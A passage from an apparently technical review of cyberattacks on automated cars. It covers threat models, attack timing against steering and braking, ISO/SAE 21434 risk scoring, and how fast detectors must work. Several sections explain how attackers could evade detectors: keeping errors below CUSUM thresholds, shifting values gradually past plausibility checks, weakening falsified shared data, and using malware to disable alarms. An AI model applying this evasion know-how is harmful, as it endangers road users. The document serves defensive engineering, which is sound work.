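Here *a* is a complete attack plan, including when the attack starts, how long it lasts and which control steps it affects. *A* is the set of plans that the attacker's access and knowledge allow, and ε limits how far each signal may change. The last condition, the stealth limit, keeps the probability of an alarm at or below *p*. The attacker does not control the road conditions *r* or the driver's behaviour *d*, but both affect the outcome of the crash. To study the probability of a hazard instead of its severity, *S* can be set to 1 if a hazard occurs in time and to 0 otherwise.

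In the invented case, *T* is six seconds. Suppose the attacker has three options. The first is to steer towards the guardrail at 1 m/s². The second is to suppress the car's braking when the queue comes into view. The third is to raise the speed slowly to 130 km/h while the speedometer still shows 100, and only then suppress the braking. If the speed rises by 0.3 m/s² and the driver does not notice, reaching 130 km/h takes 28 seconds.

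| Attack | Time until crash | With the driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the guardrail | About 1.3 s | Scrapes the rail at 5 km/h sideways | The same |
| Suppress the braking | 5.4 s | Stops 16 m short of the queue | Hits the queue at 100 km/h |
| Raise the speed, then suppress the braking | 32 s | Hits the queue at 87 km/h | Hits the queue at 130 km/h |

With all the fields filled in, the worst this attacker can do is scrape the guardrail, because the driver defeats the second attack, which suppresses the braking, and the third takes longer than the deadline allows. If the model leaves out the driver, the second attack becomes the worst. If it includes the driver but leaves out the deadline, the third does. Each of these attacks needs a different defence, so an incomplete model could lead engineers to protect the wrong part of the car.

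The definition of harm matters just as much. If success were defined as leaving the lane, the answer would always be the steering attack, and the two high-speed crashes would never appear in the results.

Zhou and colleagues published a problem of this kind with their 2022 simulations. Their attacker had to keep the commands within the limits that the car checks, and the predicted speed close to the set cruising speed. The attacker had no fixed deadline, but aimed to make a hazard as likely as possible and to cause it as soon as possible. These aims can conflict. In the simulations, steering left caused hazards in about half the time false braking took (1.33 against 2.77 seconds on average), but in far fewer runs.

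Which attack is better depends on the deadline. The braking hazards occurred at similar times, with a standard deviation of 0.10 seconds. Almost none would meet a two-second deadline, so steering left would be the better attack. With three seconds, nearly all of them would, and braking would be much better. The formula also counts all hazards equally, whether or not they lead to a crash.

### What published threat models leave open

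Few published models specify every field. The table compares that 2022 study with three others and marks a field "Open" where the model does not specify it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* uses a post-compromise model, in which the attacker has already broken in and the question is how much damage can follow. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) try to describe a realistic attacker and ask whether automated cars would still outperform human drivers under attack. In *UniAda*, Zhang and colleagues computed one perturbation for a whole driving video.

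| Field | Zhou and colleagues | *Experimental Evaluation* | Marchiori and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cause a crash | Divert or slow down the car's control | Make a model misread its input | Wrong steering and speed |
| Access | Internal messages and commands | Network and software, no hardware | Limited access to sensor data | The model's input images |
| Knowledge | Public code and documents | Full | Little about model or training data | Full |
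| Permitted changes | Commands within checked limits | Images, commands and timing | Sensor input, size open | Pixels, within a bound |
| Start time | When the car's state is dangerous | 5 s into each run | Open | Start of the recording |
| Duration | Chosen to suit the situation | 8 s | Open | Whole recording |
| Attack interval | Open | Open | Open | Every frame |
| Stealth limit | No alarms, nothing the driver notices | Avoid obvious failures, no figure | Open | Invisible to a person |
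| Road conditions | 60 mph, vehicle ahead, bend | Marked track, 1–2 m/s | Varied, no specific case | Recorded city drives |
| Who can intervene | Driver, after 2.5 s | An operator, not modelled | Driver up to Level 3, no time given | Open |
| Harm that counts | Hazards and crashes | Steering error and lag | Open | Prediction error |

None of the four studies includes severity, and only the 2022 study gives a driver reaction time. The post-compromise study used small research cars that cover at most 16 metres during its eight-second attack. Its results show which parts of the system an attack disturbs, but not whether a full-size car would crash.

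Marchiori and colleagues list response time and recovery time among their criteria but give no figures for either. They expect that a limited attacker would be easier to detect and that the driver of a Level 3 car could then take over. Whether this works depends on those two times, since the ten-second UN handover period is several times longer than a lane departure.

The same field can mean different things in two threat models. In Zhang and colleagues' model, "attack frequency" is the number of times the attacker's program refines the perturbation, not how often a bad frame reaches the car.

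### The ISO/SAE 21434 method

Manufacturers usually assess attacks with a different method, from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the method's steps. Engineers list what needs protecting and work out what harm an attack could do. They rate the impact from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

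The standard leaves the choice of feasibility method to the manufacturer and offers three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
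| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, the standard's example gives a risk of 2 if feasibility is very low. The risk is 3 if feasibility is low and 5 if it is high, as *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) explains. An attack that could kill many people therefore scores only 2 out of 5 if the assessors think hardly anyone could carry it out.

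Breier and Hou show how much the feasibility rating of a single attack can vary. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make an unprotected chip accept software it should reject. The first attacker to work this out needs months, and the attack scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Once somebody has published the method, the attack scores 11 (high) for an owner who repeats it on their own car, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee, and 21 (low) for a stranger who has to remove and replace the part unnoticed. The attack can therefore receive any of the four ratings, and if its impact is major, its risk ranges from 1 to 4.

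The simplest of the three methods has the opposite problem. Its ratings depend only on how the attacker reaches the component, and every attack that needs physical access gets a very low rating. A well-protected key would get the same rating as one that anybody could read through an open service port, even if that key unlocked a whole fleet.

### Time-to-hazard in the ratings

None of the five factors measures how quickly an attack causes harm. Elapsed time is the time taken to find a weakness and to develop and apply a way to exploit it. "Window of opportunity" describes how easily the attacker can get to the component, which is different from the critical time window in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. For a donor part bought second-hand, the window of opportunity is unlimited, even if the car on the road is vulnerable only briefly.

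The three attacks on the invented car would probably receive similar feasibility ratings, since they need the same access and much the same skill. Their times of 1.3, 5.4 and 32 seconds would not affect this rating and could affect the impact rating only indirectly. Suppressing the braking has a severe impact if nobody responds and almost none if the driver stops the car. An assessor choosing between these impact ratings is judging whether 5.4 seconds is long enough for the driver to respond, even if the assessment doesn't record that time.

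A manufacturer could fix this without changing the standard. In the description of the harm, it could state that the car hits the queue 5.4 seconds after the attack starts, and name the person or system expected to prevent the collision. Engineers could then compare that time with the fault-tolerant time interval they already calculate for failures. This would matter most for cars without a driver. *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk* points out that Level 4 and 5 vehicles must deal with attacks themselves and in real time, while a person will probably control an attack on a Level 3 car. The review therefore compares risk methods partly by how they treat the automation level.

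According to UL's *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice*, the standard's method also leaves out the attacker's motives, though it does cover whether an attack is technically possible. This gap matters for fast attacks because an attacker who wants a crash will wait for a dangerous moment, unlike one who only wants to unlock the car.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

In countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certified management system that covers development, production and the years after production ends. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also:

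- assess the risks exhaustively, including every threat on the regulation's own list
- protect the vehicle against the risks found, and test the protection before approval
- equip the vehicle type to detect and prevent attacks, and to record data for investigating them
- monitor vehicles on the road and report the results at least once a year

The approval authority must test a vehicle, either on its own or together with the manufacturer, and must refuse approval if the risk assessment, protection or testing is inadequate. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only as an example of what the authority's staff should know, and does not require its use.

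The regulation contains little about speed. It requires manufacturers to deal with threats and vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", which concerns the company's response and could mean days or months. It sets no time limit for the car itself to detect an attack, so it does not specifically rule out a detector that needs ten seconds, which would be useless against a lane departure that takes 1.4 seconds.

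The list of threats includes malicious messages on the car's internal network, such as the false commands in Zhou and colleagues' steering attack. Under the regulation, manufacturers "should" consider measures to detect these messages, whereas the car "shall" verify messages it receives from other vehicles or the roadside. The list also covers interference with sensors but omits altered road signs and projected lane markings. A manufacturer would have to include these under the general duty to assess any other relevant risk.

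### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree most about the access and knowledge fields. Some assume a strong attacker and work out how much damage could follow. The post-compromise study does this openly, and Zhou and colleagues let their attacker read and change the car's internal messages. Others argue that such assumptions make almost any attack succeed. Marchiori and colleagues expect real attackers to know little about a manufacturer's model or training data. They also expect these attackers to struggle to alter sensor data in real time and to face changing weather and traffic.

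The best evidence for this second group comes from tests on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later tests on commercial systems each used a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues then tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), all from 2023 or 2024 and from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. They took the attacks from three earlier papers and designed the stickers using publicly available detectors.

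The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. It worked in all three runs of the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when those attacks moved between research models.

Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory for signs explains much of the difference. Three of the four models still remembered a sign 60 seconds after seeing it for just one second, so an attack has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. When the researchers took this into account on research models, even attackers with full knowledge did much worse:

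| Attack | Usual success rate | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot fully explain the road results, though. All six attacks on the stop-sign function of the one car without memory failed, and both successful attacks were against a car with memory.

Those who assume strong attackers reply that an attack does not have to work on every car. Someone who buys or rents a vulnerable model can find a sticker that works on it and use it against every passing car of that model. They add that three failed runs are weak evidence that an attack does not work, since one that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. The slow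 approach gave the cameras far more chances to detect the sign, so it may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

The tests on the four cars also covered only hidden signs, although a car's memory helps an attacker who makes a false sign appear. Wang and colleagues calculated that, against research models the attacker had not seen, attacks from the same earlier paper succeeded 64.2% of the time when making false signs appear and 12.4% when hiding signs. In the car tests, the researchers recorded only whether the sign appeared on the display, not whether a car drove through a junction.

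One possible objection is that manufacturers cannot defend against everything. Breier and Hou consider it economically unrealistic to test every control unit against every physical attack. As a compromise, they suggest that assessors assume a component does not resist an attack until they have evidence that it does. In the most serious cases, that evidence must come from a test on hardware like that in the finished car. A manufacturer can then lower the rating only by showing that the attack is difficult.

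The strong attacker is the better assumption for setting time limits. How quickly a car leaves its lane depends on its motion and on how far the commands can change, so a defence that is too slow for a skilled attacker will also be too slow for a beginner using the same commands. Tests on commercial cars are more useful for deciding which attacks to deal with first. They currently give some reassurance about attacks that hide signs, but little about attacks that create false signs or attackers inside the car's network.

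### AI and the feasibility ratings

Feasibility ratings depend on how much time and skill an attack requires, and AI could reduce both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a program built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published but unpatched software vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5, open models and commercial scanning tools exploited none. In a follow-up study, teams of such programs exploited unpublished vulnerabilities. These experiments used general software, not cars, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4.

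Ratings on the points scale can be sensitive to how long an attack takes. Suppose an attack takes an expert five months, using standard equipment, public information and the expert's own car. It scores 17 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 23 makes its feasibility low. If AI cut the time to three weeks, the time score would fall to 4, because the scale has a large step between one month and six months. The total would then be 10 and the feasibility high, even if the work still needed an expert. With severe impact, the risk would rise from 3 to 5.

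No automotive study seems to have measured such an effect. *GARAGE* (2026) uses language models to draw up possible attack routes through a vehicle, based on 12,786 published vulnerabilities and 140 documents about security events. *CyberLLM* (2026) includes a system that writes and replays attacks, and evaluates it on a hand-labelled set of automotive examples. Both suggest that AI can help with parts of the work, but neither shows how much time or training it would save someone attacking a real car.

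The saving may also be smaller for cars than for ordinary software, because an attacker still has to obtain the vehicle or its parts, and a better program cannot remove the time it takes to try out a physical attack. Faster preparation would not shorten the time-to-hazard, though it could help more people find the fastest attacks.

Manufacturers do not need to wait for a precise figure. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires them to keep their risk assessments current, and cars often stay on the road for well over a decade. Manufacturers could start by recalculating the ratings of severe attacks that score low only because they take months of expert work.

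## Detecting an attack in the time available

A manufacturer that assumes a strong attacker needs a detector fast enough for the most dangerous commands that attacker could send. By the earlier calculations, the detector has about 1.9 seconds to catch false acceleration towards a slower vehicle, 0.6 seconds for a lane departure at 1 m/s² and 0.2 seconds for one at 3 m/s². A 20 Hz camera captures about 38, 12 and 4 frames in those times.

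*Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (2025) defines this limit formally. It identifies the sequences of events after which a detector must decide, because the next event could put the system into a critical state. An alarm after that point does not count as a detection. A detector's average delay is therefore less useful than the share of attacks it catches in time.

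A specification also has to limit false alarms, because a detector could catch every attack by always raising the alarm. Reducing false alarms usually means detecting attacks later or missing more of them.

### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A camera that runs at 20 Hz produces 72,000 frames an hour, so even a very low error rate adds up:

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Average time between them |
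|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 | 1 second |
| 1% | 720 | 5 seconds |
| 0.01% | 7 | 8 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 0.07 | 14 hours |

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. A driver might put up with a warning light every few days, but hard braking can cause a crash if the traffic behind is close. If 1,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day and stopped at every alarm, one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would cause ten needless stops a day across the fleet. At 20 frames per second, even that rate allows only one false alarm in 72 million frames.

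Most alarms would be false. If attackers target a given car once in 100,000 hours, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 hours produces 100 false alarms for every real attack. Drivers will probably learn to ignore the warning.

Engineers can set the detector's threshold by choosing the mean time between false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) points out that a longer time requires a higher threshold, which lets an attacker do more harm without triggering the detector.

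### Waiting for three suspicious frames

Requiring three suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it adds 0.1 seconds to detection at 20 Hz. If errors in different frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per frame would fall to one in a trillion, or about one false alarm in 1,600 years of continuous driving.

But successive frames are nearly identical. Low sun or a wet windscreen that confuses the detector in one frame is still there 0.05 seconds later. The benefit of waiting depends on how likely an error is to continue into the next frame. In this table, the detector always flags 0.01% of normal frames:

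| Chance that an error continues into the next frame | Separate errors per hour | Alarms per hour with the three-frame rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 7.2 | 0.00000007 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

When errors usually last for ten frames, the rule hardly helps. Engineers therefore have to measure the complete rule's false-alarm rate on continuous driving rather than calculate it by multiplying single-frame rates.

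Waiting for three suspicious frames in a row also makes the detector miss more attacks. Suppose it flags each attacked frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The sharper lane departure gives it four frames, so it misses 20% of those attacks. The gentler departure gives it 12 frames, so it misses only 0.15%. If a single suspicious frame were enough, it would miss one sharp attack in 10,000.

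The rule also misses sparse attacks entirely. If only one frame in eleven is bad, as in some of the tests by Sahu and colleagues, there are never three bad frames in a row. A rule that looks for three suspicious frames within a longer period would detect these attacks, but no sooner than 1.1 seconds after the first bad frame.

A running total, as used in the CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, is more flexible. The detector takes the difference between each measurement and its predicted value, subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise, and adds the result to a total that never falls below zero. It raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of half a metre and a threshold of three metres, a single error of four metres triggers the alarm at once, while a steady error of one metre triggers it after seven frames.

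An attacker who knows these settings can keep every error at half a metre, so the total stays at zero. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calls this a zero-alarm attack and compares detectors by how much damage it can still do. This is a fairer test than measuring how often they catch an attacker who doesn't try to avoid detection.

The simple filter from the discussion of false sensor inputs moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each measurement. If each measurement is half a metre above the estimate, the estimated gap grows by 0.1 metres per frame, or two metres per second. In the 1.9 seconds available in the forward case, the error reaches only 3.8 metres. Avoiding detection can therefore force an attacker to give up much of the speed that made the attack dangerous, which leaves more time for other safeguards.

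### How many false messages a car can tolerate

Berdich and Groza worked backwards from crashes to the share of false messages that a detector can be allowed to miss. They took standard models of adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking from the engineering software company MathWorks and interfered with messages on the simulated car's internal network. They assumed that a detector had already removed most of the false messages, and tested miss rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

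The simulations covered three kinds of attack. One inserted random values from the signal's permitted range, and another replayed old values with a delay of 0.1 to 1 second. The third blocked the network for up to half a second, so that the last value stayed in place.

Random values did the most harm. These are the speeds at which the car with emergency braking hit a child running into the road:

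| False signal | 5% false | 10% false | 20% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the child | No collision | 34 km/h | 45 km/h | 46 km/h |
| Relative speed | No collision | 38 km/h | 44 km/h | 49 km/h |
| Braking command | 30 km/h | 44 km/h | 44 km/h | 55 km/h |

A share of 5% was therefore already too high for emergency braking. By the pooled risk curve used earlier, the collision at 30 km/h falls in severity class S2 and those above about 40 km/h in S3. False values for the throttle, the car's own speed and the road's curvature never caused a collision.

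Cruise control tolerated more, with no collisions at 5% or 10%. At 20%, random values for four of the five signals caused collisions, with the car travelling at 65 to 94 km/h. (The 94 km/h entry may be a mistake, because the results list 3.5 metres still separating the cars.) At 50%, the car was travelling at 88 to 112 km/h. Berdich and Groza rate these crashes as severe or fatal, though they assume the vehicle ahead is stationary.

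The difference between the two systems probably comes from how much time each has to recover from false values. In one emergency-braking run, the collision came after 1.5 seconds. The model updates ten times a second, so only about 15 values had reached the brakes by then. A cruise control collision came after nearly 13 seconds, which left far more time for later, correct values to offset the false ones.

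With so few values, chance matters a great deal. If each of 15 values has a 5% probability of being false, 46% of runs contain no false value. Berdich and Groza mention no repeated runs, so chance may explain why the two signals had no collision at 5%. The cruise control results are less sensitive to chance, but a single run per setting can't show that 10% is safe.

### What miss rate follows from this

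Berdich and Groza conclude that a detector should catch 97.5% of random false values, but they never simulated the effect of the 2.5% it would miss. In an emergency with 15 values, such a detector would let at least one false value through about a third of the time. The tests show that the tolerable miss rate for emergency braking is below 5%, but not how far below.

For cruise control, they write that a detector's "false-positive rate" must not exceed 20%. A false positive is a normal message reported as an attack, but their simulations concern attacks that the detector misses, so the limit should apply to the false-negative rate. Even then, 20% is too high, because it caused collisions in the simulations. If the single runs are representative, the limit is somewhere between 10% and 20%.

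Two of their other limits go beyond what they tested. They say that a 40% miss rate for replayed messages would have severe consequences, but they tested only 20%, which caused no collision, and 50%, which did. They call a loss of communication below 500 milliseconds acceptable, but they tested nothing between 200 milliseconds and 500 milliseconds, and the 500-millisecond loss made the car hit the child at 16 to 17 km/h. Their tests therefore support only 200 milliseconds as a limit for emergency braking. With cruise control, the car again tolerated longer losses and crashed only after 3.5 seconds without communication.

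Existing detectors often miss more than these limits allow. Among the studies that Berdich and Groza reviewed, one reported a miss rate of 2.8%, but on simplified traffic with only three types of message. In another, the miss rate was usually below 10% but reached 47% for some attacks. The detector in a third study missed up to half of the replayed messages when the attacker sent them rarely.

Even the limits from the simulations are probably too generous, because the false values were random. An attacker who chose each value to weaken the braking could do more harm with the same number of messages.

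The meaning of a miss rate also depends on whether it counts messages or whole attacks. A detector that misses 5% of messages may still catch nearly every attack, because most attacks need many messages. If it misses 5% of whole attacks, the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on each attempt, and about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts on different cars.

### Plausibility checks

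A plausibility check can remove many false values that a network detector lets through. Berdich and Groza added one to the software that uses each signal. The check compares each new value with the previous one and keeps the old value if the jump is too large. This takes almost no computing time, and the function's designers know how quickly its signals can change.

For distance and relative speed, the check rejects only large increases. A sudden decrease may mean that a child has stepped into the road, so the system has to accept it. As with the trackers, accepting sudden decreases makes false braking easier to cause.

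The check prevented every cruise control collision and every emergency-braking collision with 5% or 10% of false values. The remaining results for emergency braking are mixed:

| False signal | 20% false, no check | 20% false, with check | 50% false, no check | 50% false, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the child | 45 km/h | 31 km/h | 46 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Relative speed | 44 km/h | No collision | 49 km/h | 49 km/h |
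| Braking command | 44 km/h | No collision | 55 km/h | No collision |

Some of the successes were narrow. With the check on the braking command, the car stopped 22 centimetres from the child in three of the four tests. A badly chosen limit can also delay a correct value by a tenth of a second. Berdich and Groza consider this delay insignificant, which is true when the car has distance to spare. In the earlier example of a car that could only just stop from 50 km/h, it would cause an impact at about 15 km/h.

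Such a check catches random values most easily, because they jump about. An attacker who knows the limit can stay within it by changing the value gradually. If the check allows the measured gap to grow by half a metre per reading, 20 times a second, it accepts an error of 20 metres after two seconds. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes the same weakness in satellite positioning, where conventional methods often miss a position that an attacker shifts in small steps. A better check would also use the car's own movement, because the measured gap should be shrinking if the car is closing on the vehicle ahead.

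### Comparing one sensor with another

Gradual changes are harder to hide when a second sensor measures the same thing. Suppose a camera measures the gap as 48 to 52 metres and a radar measures it as 29 to 31 metres, with each range allowing for the sensor's largest normal error. The ranges do not overlap, so at least one sensor must be wrong. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) proves the same result for groups of sensors. To stay hidden, the attacker must keep the estimates from all the groups compatible.

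The proof does not identify the false sensor. With two sensors, the car can detect only that they disagree, but a third can help determine which one to trust. Averaging the readings, as the collision warning system in the experiment by Ma and colleagues did, wastes this information.

*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) tested a cross-sensor check on a small research car that had to stop at a stop sign. An adversarial patch covered the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds during the approach. The system compared the depth camera's distance reading with the lidar's. When the two readings agreed, it used the camera's distance unchanged. The more they disagreed, the more it relied on a corrected distance, based partly on a forecast from recent readings.

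| Test | Successful stops | Delay in braking, successful stops only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 s |
| Attack | 5 of 30 | 2.65 s |
| Attack with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 s |

The correction clearly helped, but with only 30 stops, its true success rate could be from about 61% to 92%. (The paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops, not 30.) Most failures occurred when the patch stayed in place for three seconds. The forecasts extend only about 0.3 seconds ahead, so they can fill only short gaps in the data.

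Each cycle took about 49 milliseconds, including the connection to a separate computer. This would be fast enough for most of the attacks considered here but leaves no spare time in the sharpest lane departure. If an attack starts just after one frame, the next arrives 0.05 seconds later. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.1 seconds and processing takes another 0.05, which uses up the entire 0.2 seconds.

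Tsai and colleagues assume that the camera is the sensor under attack. An attacker who falsified the lidar in the same way would remove the disagreement that triggers their system's correction. According to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), attackers who know how measurements relate can often get past such comparisons, though they frequently have to compromise several sensors at once. Having to do so is a serious obstacle for an attacker at the roadside, but less of one for an attacker with access to the car's internal network.

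### When other cars supply the data

Some experimental cars also compare their own perception with data from nearby cars, which can detect objects hidden behind obstacles. An attacker can exploit this by sending false data from one of those cars. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker shifted another vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame over three frames. From these shifts, the tracker calculated a false direction of travel for that vehicle.

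Three existing checks caught only 4% to 13% of these attacks when set to flag 5% of normal data, so they did little better than chance. Two compared entire maps of the surroundings, but the attack changed less than 0.3% of the map, so the unchanged area diluted the difference. The researchers' own check compared only the area around each relevant object. It took less than five milliseconds and caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated data, but only about half of those based on recordings from real vehicles.

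The study also tested how a simulated car responded to the false data. The attack made the car brake needlessly in 9 of 12 cases and delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10. The new check flagged the attack in all 22 runs, but with so few runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13%.

The check detects mainly the unusual strength of the attacker's data, so an attacker can often evade it by sending a weaker signal. In tests on single frames of simulated data, the weaker attack moved the object to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack. The detection rate fell from at least 96% to between 9% and 15%. If success and detection are independent, the weaker attack would succeed unnoticed in 38% to 58% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for the full attack. The researchers describe their check as "not an assured cure".

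### Checking behaviour over time

A single sensor can also reveal an attack if an object's behaviour does not fit its label. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) compare an object's class with its movement. If an attack makes the detector label a car as a person, that "person" still moves and changes size in the image like a car. Their system, PercepGuard, detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world experiments with displayed and projected patterns. It also detected 99% of attacks designed to evade it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

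*VOGUES* also checks an object's parts. A person should have a head and limbs in sensible places, and these should move consistently over time. The system detected 96.78% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.29%, and attackers who knew about it needed perturbations 30 times as strong. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) combine many such clues in their system PhySense, which reasons about all the objects in a scene and how they relate. They ran parts of the computation in parallel so that it would fit into the car's control loop, and say that PhySense withstands adaptive attacks.

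These false-alarm rates may be far too high for a car. If each decision covers one object's whole path through the scene, and the car passes 600 objects an hour, a 5% rate means 30 false alarms an hour and a 3.29% rate means about 20. If the system instead made a new decision at every frame, there would be thousands an hour.

Sensor data can also be out of date and still show consistent behaviour. An attacker on the car's internal network can delay or replay genuine sensor data. As *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, a replayed lidar scan may show a car moving exactly as a car should, so PercepGuard would not flag it. Small changes to each measurement's timestamp may also stay within the tolerance the system needs to synchronise its sensors. A defence against these attacks has to verify when each measurement was made as well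 as what it contains.

### No errors in 4,450 samples

End-to-end driving models may not produce the object labels and paths that these checks need. For such models, Sahu and colleagues built AD², a small neural network that uses only the camera images. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and across two successive frames, then classifies the latest images as normal or as showing one of the three disturbances from the driving tests.

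AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics processor. In the test, it classified all 4,450 samples correctly. CyberDet, the strongest of the existing methods compared, classified 98.1% correctly but wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal samples. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

AD²'s perfect score does not rule out frequent false alarms, because only 1,780 of the samples were normal. When a test of *n* independent samples produces no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,780 samples, this upper bound is 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 Hz. Engineers would need about 3,000 hours of varied driving without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that a detector raises at most one per 1,000 hours.

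The samples were also not fully independent, because they were taken one second apart on a single route. At that rate, 1,780 samples cover at most half an hour of driving. Some normal samples combined a clean frame with a disturbed earlier one, so the number of distinct scenes may be even smaller.

AD² had also seen all three disturbances in training, though on a different route. When Sahu and colleagues applied a method that had not learned what the attacks look like, blur stood out from normal images, but false objects and coloured strips were mixed in with them. AD² might recognise a fourth type of disturbance or classify it as normal.

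AD² would be fast enough even on a processor 50 times slower, where each decision would take only eight milliseconds. But the researchers did not connect it to a driving car, so they did not test whether its alarms would have prevented any of the collisions.

### Attackers who know the detector

Researchers have tested only some of these methods against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it:

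| Check | What an adaptive attacker has to do | Result against such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Jump between readings | Change the value gradually | Not tested by Berdich and Groza |
| Camera against lidar | Falsify both consistently | Not tested by Tsai and colleagues |
| Class against movement | Make the object move like its false class | 99% detected, with 5% false alarms |
| Parts of an object | Falsify the parts as well | Perturbation has to be 30 times as strong |
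| Shared data around an object | Weaken the false data | Detection falls to 9–15% |
| AD² | Keep cameras and frames consistent | Not tested by Sahu and colleagues |

Sahu and colleagues argue that attackers would find it difficult to adapt to AD², because they would need very precise sound or radio patterns in a noisy environment. This is plausible for blur and electromagnetic interference, but less convincing for their digital attack. In that attack, the attacker already controls individual pixels and could adjust them until both the driving model and a copy of the detector give the desired result.

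Some of the attacker's advantage comes from knowing the exact threshold. The 2021 study on moving target defence therefore suggests changing it at random between periods. A strict setting limits hidden attacks, and a lenient one reduces false alarms. An attacker who doesn't know which setting is active must stay within the strict limit or risk detection. But a fast attack may need only two seconds, and an attacker could gamble on the lenient setting being active.

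Combining checks helps most when they use different data. A limit on sudden jumps forces the attacker to act slowly, which gives a comparison with a second sensor more time to reveal the growing error. Two neural networks that process the same camera image may fail together.

### Attackers inside the car's software

A detector that examines sensor data cannot recognise an attack that leaves the data unchanged. In Zhou and colleagues' steering attack on the left-hand bend, only the commands were false and the camera images were genuine, so AD² would have found no disturbance in the images.

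An attacker who runs software on the driving computer can also interfere with the detector. The malicious code could switch off the alarm, show the detector clean images while the driving model receives altered ones, or change a command after the detector has checked it. It could also read the detector's randomly chosen threshold from memory. A detection rate measured in the laboratory therefore does not show how well the detector would protect a vehicle on the road against such an attacker.

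At least one check therefore has to run on hardware that the attacker cannot alter, preferably with its own sensor, and it must respond in time. When Zhou and colleagues gave emergency braking its own camera, the car still braked too late in nearly half of the runs.

The best place for this check is just before the actuators, where it can test the final command wherever that command came from. It should compare the command with the car's situation as well as with fixed limits, because the steering attack worked even within OpenPilot's limits.

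Secure hardware can also confirm that the driving software is unaltered. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* considers this check for data shared between cars, but says it needs dedicated hardware and adds too much delay for real-time communication. Checking the software when the car starts would avoid most of that delay, but would not detect code an attacker inserts later.

A sensitive detector also gives attackers a new target. If a single disturbed frame is enough to stop the car, an attacker can trigger the detector and force a needless stop by briefly blurring the camera, without deceiving the driving model.

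## What the car should do once an attack is detected

Once a detector raises an alarm, something still has to correct the steering or apply the brakes in the time that remains. The simplest defences need no detector, and they give all the others more time.

### Limits on steering and acceleration

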